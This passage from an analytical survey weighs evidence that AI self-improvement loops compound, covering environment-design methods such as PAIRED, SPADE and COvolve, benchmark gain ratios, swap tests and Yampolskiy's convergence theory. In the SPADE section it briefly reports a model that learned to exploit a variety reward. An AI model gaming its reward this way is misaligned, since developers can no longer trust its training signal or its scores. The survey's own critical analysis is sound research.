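Neither of these models guarantees that a particular training method will work. Some methods for generating environments do come with theorems, most of which treat training as a game between an agent and whatever designs its tasks. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced an influential example, PAIRED, which is designed to keep tasks difficult but solvable.

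In one of their experiments, a network called the adversary builds a maze by placing the walls, the goal and the starting position. Two agents then try to reach the goal. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is on the adversary's side. PAIRED estimates the protagonist's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible result, as

regret = antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

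The adversary and antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. The adversary gets nothing from an impossible maze, which both agents fail, or from a maze they solve equally well, because the difference is zero in both cases. Because faster solutions earn more, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to find a harder one.

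Agents trained this way solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another difficult maze in 18%. Agents trained on random mazes solved neither. Agents trained with an adversary that was trained only to make them fail solved the labyrinth in 10% of attempts and the other maze in 0%.

The guarantee concerns a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues treat the adversary and antagonist as a single player whose gain is always the protagonist's loss. They prove that if this player and the protagonist are in equilibrium, the protagonist has a minimax-regret strategy, meaning its largest regret in any maze is as small as any strategy can make it. By this standard, a strategy whose regret is at most 0.2 is better than one that does slightly better in most mazes but has a regret of 0.5 in one of them.

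The theorem doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents together may not converge. Later work sometimes omits this caveat. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), for instance, cites PAIRED for the claim that the student's strategy "will converge" to minimax regret.

In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) say PAIRED is unlikely to reach its equilibrium, because both sides are neural networks and theory gives little assurance that such games settle. They replace the adversary, a network that invents mazes, with a set of probabilities for choosing among existing ones. They also reward the new adversary for spreading its choices and let it learn much faster than the agent. They prove that, with these changes, training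 reaches a point where small adjustments to the agent no longer help much.

This was the field's first proof of convergence, but it does not guarantee minimax regret across all possible mazes. The agent may be only locally optimal, meaning that a very different strategy could be much better. The proof covers the best version found during training, which may not be the final one. It also requires a finite, unchanging set of tasks, bounded rewards and a zero-sum game.

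The practical version of the method breaks several of these conditions. It can bring in new tasks during training, and it often selects them by learnability, which is p(1 − p) for an agent that succeeds with probability p. This score is highest at p = 0.5 and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. On XLand-Minigrid, a harder benchmark, Monette and colleagues greatly improved on earlier methods, but only when they used learnability, for which they have no convergence proof. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that calculating regret exactly requires the best possible strategy for every task, so researchers have to approximate it in complex environments.

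When the loop reaches equilibrium, the agent can stop learning even though it could still improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that the adversary may keep choosing tasks in which the agent can't improve. For example, if the agent's regret can't fall below 0.3 in a maze with hidden information, and is 0.2 but could fall to zero in another maze, the adversary keeps choosing the first and the agent never practises the second. The paper introduces a refined objective and an algorithm that continues learning in such cases.

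All these guarantees also depend on the range of possible tasks. PAIRED can rearrange walls, but it can't add a locked door unless a developer has included doors as an option. A perfect minimax-regret agent for these mazes would be an excellent maze solver, but it could learn nothing more from the loop.

### Cycling, forgetting and COvolve

Two competing learners can also cycle without lasting improvement. Suppose an environment generator makes mazes whose exits are always on the left, and the agent learns to turn left. The generator then moves the exits to the right, and the agent learns to turn right but forgets how to turn left, so the generator can switch back. A chart of the agent's gains on each round's mazes would look like steady progress, although the agent never learns to handle both kinds.

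Kumar and colleagues avoid cycling in Core War by making each new warrior compete against all earlier champions. Warriors from a single round were too specialized. Together they could beat or match 283 of 294 human-designed warriors, but each one alone beat only about 28%. The larger set of opponents encourages more general strategies. It also reduces how much each new champion changes the next round's task, which pushes the loop towards a stable point.

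*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) keeps an archive of environments and strategies, which GPT-5.2 writes as Python code. The model first writes several strategies for the current environment, and the system keeps the most successful one. The model then writes several variations on the environment, and the system keeps the one in which the existing strategies do worst. The environments include mazes with keys and locked doors, and city streets with increasingly aggressive drivers.

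After testing every strategy in every archived environment, the system calculates a mixed-strategy equilibrium, which assigns each strategy a probability of being used. Suppose strategy A succeeds 90% of the time in the first environment and 20% in the second, while strategy B succeeds 30% and 80% of the time, respectively. Using A alone guarantees a success rate of only 20%, and using B alone guarantees only 30%. Choosing A with probability 5/12 and B with probability 7/12 succeeds 55% of the time in either environment, the best guarantee these strategies can provide.

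That guarantee applies only to environments already in the archive, and GPT-5.2 writes the next one specifically to defeat the mixture. The system also chooses from a handful of candidates, so there may be a much better strategy or a much harder environment that GPT-5.2 didn't generate. The success rate at equilibrium doesn't measure progress either, because 55% in a hard archive can reflect more skill than 90% in an easy one.

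The mixture prevented forgetting in the experiments. It maintained its performance across the archive, while strategies that GPT-5.2 wrote for the newest environment did worse in older ones. In a simulated town it had not encountered, the mixture scored 0.71 out of 1, compared with 0.62 for the latest strategy alone and 0.13 for a mixture with equal probabilities. These averages come from only two runs, so they are weak evidence that the mixture outperforms the latest strategy. In three standard mazes, the equilibrium mixture and the latest strategy both scored 1.

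COvolve retains skills by storing old strategies, not by training one agent that has them all. GPT-5.2, which creates the improvements, never changes, so it gets no better at creating them. The model's ability matters, since the older GPT-4.1 wrote simpler environments and weaker strategies. The range of tasks also depends on people, because Sygkounas and colleagues rely on hand-written functions to keep the environments solvable. They leave formal guarantees about the progression of difficulty to future work.

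### Yampolskiy's convergence theory

Yampolskiy makes a much broader claim, that all self-improving systems aiming for superintelligence will end up with the same design, wherever they start. He presents this under the heading "RSI Convergence Theorem" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), but describes it as an intuition and offers no proof.

Yampolskiy assumes that intelligence has an upper limit. He argues that different systems would eventually reach it, perhaps by different routes, and then shrink their code to become faster until they find the smallest program with maximum intelligence. He expects this program to be a practical relative of AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make perfectly rational decisions if it had infinite computing power.

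Yampolskiy gives three reasons the systems might not converge: intelligence may have no upper limit, several equally short programs may reach the maximum, or the systems may be specialized for different environments. The third is likely in practice, since developers train systems for different work on different hardware.

The step from speed to small size is the weakest, because the shortest program is often not the fastest. A program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible continuation could fit on a page, but it would take far too long to choose a move. A faster program might store millions of already analysed positions, which makes it longer. Systems under pressure to be fast could therefore end up with large and quite different designs.

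No system, however intelligent, can have a general procedure for determining the length of the shortest program that does a given job. A self-improving system might therefore find very short programs without ever knowing whether a shorter one exists. Yampolskiy mentions a related obstacle, Rice's theorem, which rules out any general test for whether a program has a property such as high intelligence.

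Yampolskiy also speculates that systems with the same design could cooperate without communicating, because each would know that the other reasons identically. But a shared design would not be enough, because AIXI specifies how to pursue a reward but not what the reward is. Two AIXI systems could therefore have opposite goals.

The paper also reviews reasons to think self-improvement is bounded. One is Mahoney's proof about programs that repeatedly rewrite themselves. If the process receives nothing from outside, the first version and the number n are enough to reconstruct version n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so the millionth version contains only about 20 bits of information beyond the first version and a fixed overhead. Like the data-processing inequality, this limits how much new information a program can contain, not how useful it can become.

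Yampolskiy sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. His argument is that if a program can rewrite itself to solve a problem, the rewriting is part of the solution, so the program could already solve the problem. The proof holds only if a program's present ability includes everything it might eventually do. If ability is measured under a time limit, the contradiction disappears, because the rewritten program may solve in an hour a problem that the original could not solve in that time.

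Despite these limits, Yampolskiy thinks current systems are probably very far from the maximum, and that a system approaching it would still seem superintelligent to people. If so, a self-improving system could settle at a stable point, end up with the same design as its rivals, and still bring about a singularity in the loose sense.

### What each meaning requires

- For a loop to settle at a stable point, its elasticity has to be below 1 near that point, and the tasks, data and verifier have to stop changing or change less and less. Competing learners also have to avoid cycling. To gain the benefits of an equilibrium, each side must have found its best response, and the benefits extend only to the tasks in the game.
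- For different systems to end up alike, there has to be a single stable point that all of them can reach, and they need similar tasks, resources and goals. Yampolskiy's theory also needs an upper limit to intelligence, a unique shortest program that reaches it, and some way and reason to find that program.
- For a singularity in the loose sense, an elasticity below 1 could be enough if the ceiling is high and the rounds are short.
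- For a singularity in the mathematical sense, the elasticity can't stay below 1, and the rounds have to get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

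## Do the gains compound over repeated rounds?

Premise 4 requires that the gains do not shrink from round to round. A loop can therefore improve an agent in every round and still fail the premise, because shrinking gains add up without compounding. To test the premise, researchers need to score the agent after each of several rounds on a test that the loop did not create. They also need a control agent that gets the same amount of training without the loop, because extra training alone often raises scores.

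POET, the obstacle-course algorithm from 2019, ran for thousands of rounds. Its developers found that it often taught robots to cross courses they could not learn through direct training, so the easier courses along the way mattered. But POET measured progress on courses it had generated itself. Newer systems use language models and can draw on a much wider range of tasks, but many of their experiments stop after two to five rounds.

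### Raising the difficulty as the agent improves

*SimWorld Studio* tested a loop between SimCoder, its world-building agent, and a navigation agent that runs on Qwen3.5-9B. SimCoder built a batch of tasks at one of eight difficulty levels, with longer routes and more obstacles at the higher levels. The navigation agent attempted the batch and wrote rules based on its failures, such as turning around first if the goal is behind it. If its success rate passed a threshold, SimCoder moved up a level. Neither model's weights changed.

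The agent then succeeded 90% of the time on an outside benchmark, SimWorld-MMNav, compared with 72% for an agent trained only at level 3 and 50% for an agent without this training. The level-3 agent stopped improving about halfway through its training. The first agent did worse each time the level rose, then recovered.

This is a good control, and it clearly shows that changing the difficulty helps. It is weaker evidence on compounding, because SimCoder did not become a better builder as the agent improved. It moved through eight difficulty levels that the researchers had defined, and the difficulty could not rise past the eighth. The benchmark also leaves little room for further gains. It is much easier than the navigation tasks in SimWorld Studio's own test cities, where the untrained Qwen3.5-9B reached a given coordinate only 0.4% of the time.

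Making training environments progressively harder may not require feedback from the agent. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) generates increasingly hard versions of command-line environments without using the training agent's attempts. Two Qwen3.6 models trained on these successive versions kept receiving useful learning signals and outperformed models trained by co-evolution. Some of the benefit attributed to co-evolution may therefore come from training on tasks that get steadily harder, which a developer could prepare in advance.

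### One model that builds and solves

SimWorld Studio never trains its environment builder. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single Qwen3 model both to write environments as Python programs and to solve them, and the rewards from both tasks update the same weights.

For each environment, the model also writes a hint, which may describe a strategy but may not give the answer. It then attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. A large gap between the average rewards means the task is solvable but the model can't yet solve it unaided. This gap stands in for regret, the quantity that PAIRED's adversary tries to increase. It makes up 40% of the builder's reward, and the other 60% depends on how close the solver's success rate is to the 40–60% range.

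The main run trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 400 steps, with new environments every four steps, or about 100 rounds. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning, none of which the model trained on.

| Training of the 30B model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| Environments that the model wrote once, before training | 51.4 |
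| RLVE, a set of environments that people designed | 53.0 |
| Environments that GPT-5.5 wrote once, before training | 53.0 |
| SPADE without a memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without outside documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE with neither memory nor training for the builder | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

The versions without memory or documents reached their best scores near step 111 and then declined, in some cases scoring below the untrained model on individual benchmarks. The agent trained in GPT-5.5's environments peaked near step 175. Full SPADE was still the strongest late in the run. Its share of useful environments, those the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time, rose to about a third. The share of physics environments that gave away the governing formula by printing it at the start fell from 25% to 5%.

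This is the best evidence here that a loop can keep working for many rounds when training improves the builder too. But a run can stay ahead in late rounds while gaining less per round than it did early on, and the whole run added 8.1 points. The model also improved most on tasks close to what it had practised, gaining an average of 13.2 points on the four reasoning categories most like the generated games and 2.9 points on the other four benchmarks.

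In a separate experiment, SPADE wrote simulated tools and replaced its environments every eight steps, for about 50 rounds. The 30B model's score on ACEBench-Agent, an outside test of tool use, rose from 62.0 to 75.9. This experiment compared SPADE with published results from other systems, which used different data and training budgets, so it can't isolate the effect of the loop.

In their survey of self-improvement, Liu and colleagues describe three related systems. Absolute Zero trains one model to propose tasks and solve them, and runs code to check the answers. R-Zero alternates between training a challenger that sets problems and a solver that answers them. EvoEnv trains one model to write and solve Python environments, and checks that each environment is new and suitably difficult for the solver.

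All such systems risk running out of new tasks. Without outside documents, SPADE wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row between steps 290 and 312. The SPADE paper cites similar results from Ivison (2026), in which a model that wrote tasks without outside text ended up producing a few nearly identical programs. Rewarding the model for variety helped only until it learned to exploit the reward.

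### Gains from one round to the next

*Agent-World* reports scores after each of two rounds. At the start of a round, GPT-OSS-120B writes new tasks in a sample of environments, and the agent in training attempts them. A diagnostic agent, also running on GPT-OSS-120B, then identifies the environments where that agent did worst and writes guidelines for new tasks. The system enlarges the databases in those environments, generates tasks that target the weaknesses, and continues training the agent on them. The researchers ran this process on their own 14B agent and on EnvScaler-8B, another team's agent, and measured the results on three outside benchmarks.

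| Agent and benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World-14B, τ²-Bench | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 0.58 |
| Agent-World-14B, BFCL v4 | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 0.36 |
| Agent-World-14B, MCP-Mark (Postgres) | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 0.26 |
| EnvScaler-8B, τ²-Bench | 37.9 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 0.61 |
| EnvScaler-8B, BFCL v4 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 50.0 | 0.60 |
| EnvScaler-8B, MCP-Mark (Postgres) | 9.5 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 0.27 |

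The improvement in EnvScaler-8B shows that the process also works on an agent it did not produce. But the second gain was smaller than the first in all six cases. According to the researchers, early rounds mainly fix common mistakes in unfamiliar environments, and later rounds deal with what remains, especially long and complicated tasks.

Individual ratios in the table are imprecise. The Postgres part of MCP-Mark has 21 tasks, and the researchers averaged eight runs, so a gain of 1.8 points is about three more successes in 168 attempts. The τ²-Bench scores for the 14B agent also differ between the table and the paper's text, where they rise from 45.3 to 50.5, although the table's final score matches the main results. No control agent received the same extra training on untargeted tasks, so the diagnosis and targeting may account for only part of the gains.

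*RSI-Anything* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer sequence. Its framework uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, and feedback from the chosen actions can then update the agent, the world model or both. The framework keeps a new version only if that version passes a set of checks. In one experiment, five successive versions of a 4B model that plans laboratory procedures scored 21.80, 38.03, 41.99, 44.56 and 46.01 on 200 tasks from the LabHorizon benchmark. The successive gains were 16.23, 3.96, 2.57 and 1.45 points.

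The scores never fall, but scores will tend not to fall in any system that discards failed updates. The experiment also has no control that uses the same training without the world model. It tracks the agent's improvement but doesn't show whether that improvement made the world model better.

Another experiment in *RSI-Anything* tested the other half of the loop by keeping a program-repairing agent fixed and updating the world model that chose among its proposed repairs. Success rose from 29.2% to 31.2%, or 12 more successes in 600 attempts. In a third experiment, on clicking checkboxes, the researchers updated both parts. Success rose from 51% to 79% and then to 99%, but a control system reached 98%. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to evaluate both parts together over several rounds to show that the two keep improving each other.

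WebEvolver, World-VLA-Loop and VLAW also retrain a world model and an agent in turn, as Liu and colleagues describe. WebEvolver got past the usual plateau, which is evidence that updating the world model helps, but each update also adds new recordings. To show that the agent's greater skill made the difference, researchers would have to compare the agent with a less skilled one that collected the same number of recordings.

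*AgentGarten* (2026) shows how a short series of rounds can mislead. Its agents attempt a task in a virtual world and write down what they learned in a "playbook", which new agents read before the next round. Each of the four worlds ran for four rounds, with one scored attempt per round on the same task the agents were practising. The worlds don't change, and no control group works without playbooks.

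| World | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing with a dog (engagement score) | 13 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| Two cars crossing a one-lane bridge (seconds, lower is better) | 71 | 68 | 45 | 41 |
| Herding sheep (score out of 100) | 60 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| Moving rocks with a loader (score out of 100) | 30 | 0 | 30 | 90.9 |

Each round had only one attempt, so luck could explain much of the pattern in each system's last three scores, which on their own might suggest that the loader's gains were accelerating and the sheepdogs' had stopped.

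*AgentGarten* also describes a game of hide-and-seek in which agents built shelters by round 4 and used ramps to climb over walls by round 10. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, agents that started with no knowledge needed about 25 million training episodes to reach the first stage and about 100 million to reach the second. *AgentGarten* cautions against using these figures to calculate relative efficiency, because its agents already knew from pretraining what walls and ramps are for. This suggests that first rounds can be so productive partly because the agent is learning to apply knowledge it already has, which is in limited supply.

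### How to read a sequence of gains

*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop between a model and its harness. The loop doesn't use a simulator, but its scores are a convenient example of how to interpret gains. A second language model, the critic, analyzes failed attempts and proposes changes to the harness, such as correcting a tool's definition or adding an automatic retry. The system keeps a change if it fixes the problem without making other results worse. The model then trains on successful attempts made with the new harness.

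The researchers ran two rounds with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and tested them on three mathematics competitions of 30 problems each. The average score was 58.5 with an improved harness but no training, 73.5 after the first full round and 78.9 after the second. The gains were 15.0 and 5.4 points, and their ratio is

r = 5.4/15.0 = 0.36

If every later gain were also 0.36 times the one before, the total gain would approach

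15.0 + 5.4 + 1.9 + … = 15.0/(1 − 0.36) = 23.4 points

The average score would then level off at about 81.9, only three points above where the experiment stopped. If the score rose in proportion to the logarithm of capability, this ratio would also equal the loop elasticity.

The gains Chen and colleagues report add together, but the second was about a third the size of the first, so they don't show the "genuine compounding self-improvement" the paper claims. Some of the first gain may have come from training alone, because there was no control model trained with an unchanged harness. The tests were also not fully independent of the loop, because in one long run the system tuned its harness on the problems from the 2024 AIME, one of the three competitions used as tests.

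The results vary widely around the average. The 8B model gained 20.7 points and then 0.7 on the 2024 AIME, a ratio of 0.03. On the 2025 AIME, it gained 9.8 and then 11.6, a ratio of 1.18. One problem in a 30-problem competition is worth 3.3 points, so a few problems can move a ratio across 1 and change whether the result, taken alone, suggests growing gains.

Even if the scores were exact, two gains would give only one ratio, which is too few to check whether the ratio stays constant. The table shows three rules that fit gains of 15.0 and 5.4 points equally well. In each rule, n is the round number.

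| Gain in round n | Third gain | Total gain in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 15 × 0.36ⁿ⁻¹ | 1.9 | 23.4 |
| 15/n^1.47 | 3.0 | About 41 |
| 15/(1 + 1.78(n − 1)) | 3.3 | No limit, if the scale has none |

The rules imply very different futures, but their predictions for the third round differ by only 1.4 points, or just over one of the 90 problems in the three competitions.

The laboratory planner from *RSI-Anything* shows that this is a practical problem. Its second gain was 0.24 times its first. If that ratio had held, the score would have leveled off at 43.3, but the fourth version scored 44.56. The later ratios were 0.65 and 0.56, and if the last one persisted, the score would level off near 48. The gains shrank every time, but much more slowly than the first two suggested.

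First gains are often unusually large because they include one-time improvements, such as a model learning the answer format a benchmark expects or a developer fixing a bug. In the run of over 200 hours on the 2024 AIME, the first harness crashed after 32 seconds. Version 3, the first to complete the evaluation, scored 59.6%, and the later versions, up to version 22, added only 3.7 points. Ratios that count such a repair as the first gain make the later decline in gains look steeper than it is.

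Scores with a maximum of 100 also make compounding hard to judge, because gains in points must eventually shrink, whatever happens to capability. In the checkbox experiment, success rose by 28 points and then by 20. But the failure rate fell from 49% to 21% and then to 1%, so the share of remaining failures that each update eliminated grew from 57% to 95%.

Converting scores into odds, the number of successes per failure, reduces the problem because odds have no maximum. For Co-Harness, the odds roughly doubled in the first round, from 1.4 to 2.8, and rose by about 35% in the second, to 3.7, so the gains shrank on this scale too. Odds still depend on which problems are in the test, however, and a test of how long or complicated a task an agent can complete would be more informative.

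### Restarting the gains

In the published scores, gains usually shrink over repeated rounds. They shrank in all six of Agent-World's comparisons, at every step of the laboratory planner's progress, and in five of the six Co-Harness comparisons. A defender of premise 4 can reply that these plateaus are local, because a loop that has exhausted one model, set of tasks or body of data can start again with a better one.

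The evidence that larger models gain more is mixed. SPADE improved on the untrained model by 5.2 points at 4 billion parameters, 5.7 at 8 billion and 8.1 at 30 billion. Training on environments the same models had written in advance added only 1.0 to 1.2 points at every size, which suggests larger models make better use of an adaptive builder. SPADE's lead over the human-designed RLVE set also grew, from 1.6 points to 5.3, but partly because training on RLVE made the largest model worse at mathematics.

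In Co-Harness, the 32B model's greater size gave it a higher score than the 8B model, but there is no sign that its gains were shrinking more slowly. Averaged over the three competitions, the second round added 6.6 points to the 8B model's score and 4.2 to the 32B model's. The larger model had less room to improve, and the round eliminated about a fifth of each model's remaining errors.

Stronger evidence supports using harder and more varied tasks. With such tasks, SimWorld Studio's agent improved past the point where an agent trained at a fixed level stopped improving. SPADE's average score was 58.3 with environments for six types of reasoning and 53.7 with environments for two. But adding more environments of a similar kind eventually helps less. As *Agent-World* increased the number of training environments from zero to 1,978, the average score on four groups of tasks rose from 18.4 to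 38.5, with smaller improvements after the first 500. *SPADE* also reports that its builder can't produce environments more complex than its underlying model can express, so the supply of harder tasks may run out until somebody provides a larger model.

SPADE is also the clearest test of fresh data. Its builder drew on a pool of 15,000 documents about mathematics and science, with a new sample in each round. By one measure of variety, 100 of its environments were equivalent to 68 completely different ones, compared with 4 without the documents. In addition to the documents, the full system needed a builder that adapted to the solver. GPT-5.5 also used the documents to write its fixed set of environments, but the agent trained on that set peaked before the halfway point.

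These restarts can keep progress going without making it compound. Suppose every new model allows another series of gains like those in Co-Harness, worth 23.4 points on a suitably harder test, and developers release a new model every year. The loop would then contribute about the same amount each year, at a pace set by the developers. For its contribution to grow, the loop would have to make the next model arrive sooner or make the next series of gains larger. SPADE supplies its own harder tasks, but people wrote its documents, chose the size of its model and designed the algorithm that trains it.

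## Does a more capable agent become a better improver of agents?

Agents would have to become good at AI research to take over the design of algorithms like the one that trains SPADE. That research involves choosing experiments, training models, rewriting harnesses and telling real gains from lucky ones. Premise 5 requires agents to become good at this work, and the premise could fail even if every round produced a more capable agent.

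### Why a rising score is not enough

Suppose an agent's first update adds 2 points to its score and its second adds 5. The agent may have become better at improving itself, or the first update may have made it easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) illustrate the problem in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would add 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one looks better by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good. They also prove that if every version of a system comes with its own improver, collecting more records of such runs can't separate the two explanations.

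Gains can also shrink while the improver gets better, because the remaining problems are harder. The shrinking gains in Agent-World and Co-Harness therefore count against premise 4 but don't refute premise 5.

The frozen-copy test, or swap test, avoids this confusion by giving the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget. Researchers must then compare the results on tasks that neither improver used. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes two versions. In one, both improvers receive the same data, so the test shows how well each uses it. In the other, each collects its own data under the same limits, so the test also measures how well each chooses what to collect. Either version should cover several starting systems, because a new improver may work only with the agent it developed alongside.

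The test must also require a comparable further gain rather than a fixed score. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that a fixed level can become easier to reach without further improvement becoming easier. An agent that scores 70 needs a smaller gain to reach 75 than one that scores 50, whichever is the better improver.

Few researchers have run such a test. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 26 of which claim a better improver. Of these, 23 make some related comparison, but only four give the old and new improvers identical starting systems and equal budgets. In one of the four, STOP, a language model rewrites a program that improves other programs. The rewriting made the program a better improver when the model was GPT-4, but not when it was the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, which suggests that a model needs a certain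 level of skill to improve its own improver.

### A better improver with shrinking gains

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran another of the four tests in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. Their system, MetaRSI-v1, improves the open model Qwen3.5-35B by turning its past attempts into training data, editing its harness and retraining its weights. A scheduler decides what to do next. After each term (a complete sequence of steps on a fixed budget), a meta agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions. Qwen fills all of these roles, so no stronger model acts as a teacher.

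The first term raised Qwen's average score on four coding, science and mathematics benchmarks from 40.0 to 50.9. The researchers then made two copies of the improved system. In the second term, the original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and the updated improver added 7.2 to the other. The updated improver did better on all four benchmarks. The figures are averages over five runs. This is direct evidence that a system can make its own improver better.

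Tan and colleagues continued both paths for five terms.

| | Original improver | Updated improver |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in term 1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Gain in term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total after five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

Between terms 2 and 5, each gain averaged 0.52 times the previous one with the original improver and 0.58 times with the updated one. If those ratios persisted, the totals would level off near 21.5 points with the original and 28.1 with the updated one, so the better improver would raise the limit but not remove it. The better path ended with an average of only about 66 out of 100, so the benchmarks' maximum score isn't the main reason the gains shrank. Tan and colleagues explain that their methods rearrange ability the model already has, so anything really new must come from outside. The meta agent also never changes.

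The paper describes the result as compounding because the updated improver's cumulative lead grew every term. But the lead it gained within a single term fell from 2.3 points to 0.7. Only the second term isolates the effect of swapping the improver, because after that the two improvers were working on different systems.

The test is also limited as evidence for premise 5, because the meta agent improved the scheduler's instructions. The test shows that better instructions make a better improver, not that an agent becomes a better improver by becoming more capable at other tasks.

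### Putting a better research agent in charge

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent writes and tests code for tasks such as training a model or improving another agent's harness. In the outer loop, a second research agent rewrites the first agent's code and keeps a rewrite if it scores higher on hidden data than every earlier version.

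In eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the inner agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people at the company Weco had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the human-developed agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any used to select the final agent.

The researchers then tested whether a discovered agent would run the outer loop better than Weco's agent, which had been running it until then. They used the best agent from the first 50 steps for three new runs and Weco's agent for three others. All six runs lasted 50 steps and started from the same inner agent. Final scores averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with Weco's. The discovered agent's runs came close to their final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others, but Srikanth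 and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a firmer answer would cost too much.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the final scores typically vary by 0.01 between runs and the true difference is 0.005. Researchers would need about 64 runs on each side for an 80% chance of detecting it. If each run takes four days, as 50 steps did in the main run, the 128 runs would take 512 days of running time. Both sides also finished close to the main run's best score of 0.778, so they may have been approaching the same limit, which would hide any difference between them. The test does show that an agent rewritten by AI can do the outer job about as well as one that took people two years to build.

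### Skill at tasks and skill at improving

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains when getting better at a task should also make an agent better at improving itself. In an earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code, so getting better at coding also makes it better at rewriting itself. An agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at rewriting itself as a result. In the paper's new system, one program contains both the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes, and the agent can rewrite both.

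They measure an improver's ability with improvement@k, or imp@k. The improver stays fixed and gets k attempts to produce a better agent. Then

imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

where separate validation data determine which new agent is best.

The researchers took improvers developed on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and gave each one 50 attempts at the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver had a median imp@50 of zero. Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine also scored about zero, although its agents had become much better at the first two tasks. Improvers from the new system could rewrite their own methods, and had added a lasting memory and ways of tracking performance. They produced large gains. In this experiment, agents became better improvers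 by practicing changes to the improvement method, not through task skill alone.

The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so fixing the format may account for some of the gain. The improvers also brought their task-solving code, so Chen and colleagues don't count this as a swap test. In a further experiment, nearly all the benefit was attributed to the improver. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

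In *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), each new version of a system carries out the next round of its own improvement. In one run, Qwen3.8-27B started with a very simple harness and instructions to improve its use of knowledge. It rewrote the harness, and its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised accuracy to 88.0%. The updated system could therefore continue the work, but the run doesn't show that it was a better improver than the original, because the two gains were equal and the original system never attempted the second step from the same point.

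The researchers then gave the same job to two much stronger models.

| Improver | SimpleQA | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 82.0% | 65.2% | 53.3% | – |
| The system itself | 88.0% | 53.0% | 66.7% | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.6% | 56.6% | 53.3% | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 4.9 |

GPT-6 Astra left the SimpleQA score unchanged, though it should have won easily if general ability determined skill at improving agents. Low effort may partly explain this result. Each improver had 30 hours, but GPT-6 Astra stopped after less than five and GPT-5.6 Sol after little more than one, and neither retrained the model. The comparison therefore measures what the improvers did, which may be much less than they could have done. Each had only one run, so luck may also have affected the results. The self-improving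 system's SimpleQA score rose, but its science score fell by 12 points.

### A simulator made of past searches

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-RSI*, improve part of the improver inside a simulator. Their system searches for better solutions to technical problems, such as a faster program for a graphics chip. A language model writes each attempt. A search strategy, itself a piece of code, decides which attempts to develop further, how many to run at once and when to stop. Each round has three steps:

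1. The current strategy directs a real search. The system records every attempt and its measured score in a tree, where each attempt branches off from the one it builds on.
2. The finished tree becomes a simulator. When a different strategy chooses an attempt to develop, the simulator returns the recorded result. Nothing has to run again, so a simulated search costs very little.
3. A language model studies the simulated searches and writes three new versions of the strategy. The system tests them and the current version on every stored tree. The version that best combines good solutions, few attempts and parallel work directs the next real search, which adds another tree.

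Every score in this simulator is a real measurement, but the simulator contains only what earlier strategies tried. Suppose an old strategy stopped pursuing an approach after two attempts, when a third would have succeeded. A new strategy that made a third attempt would find no recorded result and get no credit for persisting. The simulator can reward skipping dead ends and stopping sooner, but it can't directly reward the discovery of anything new. The chosen strategy never does worse on average than the current one in the simulator, but this isn't guaranteed in the next real search.

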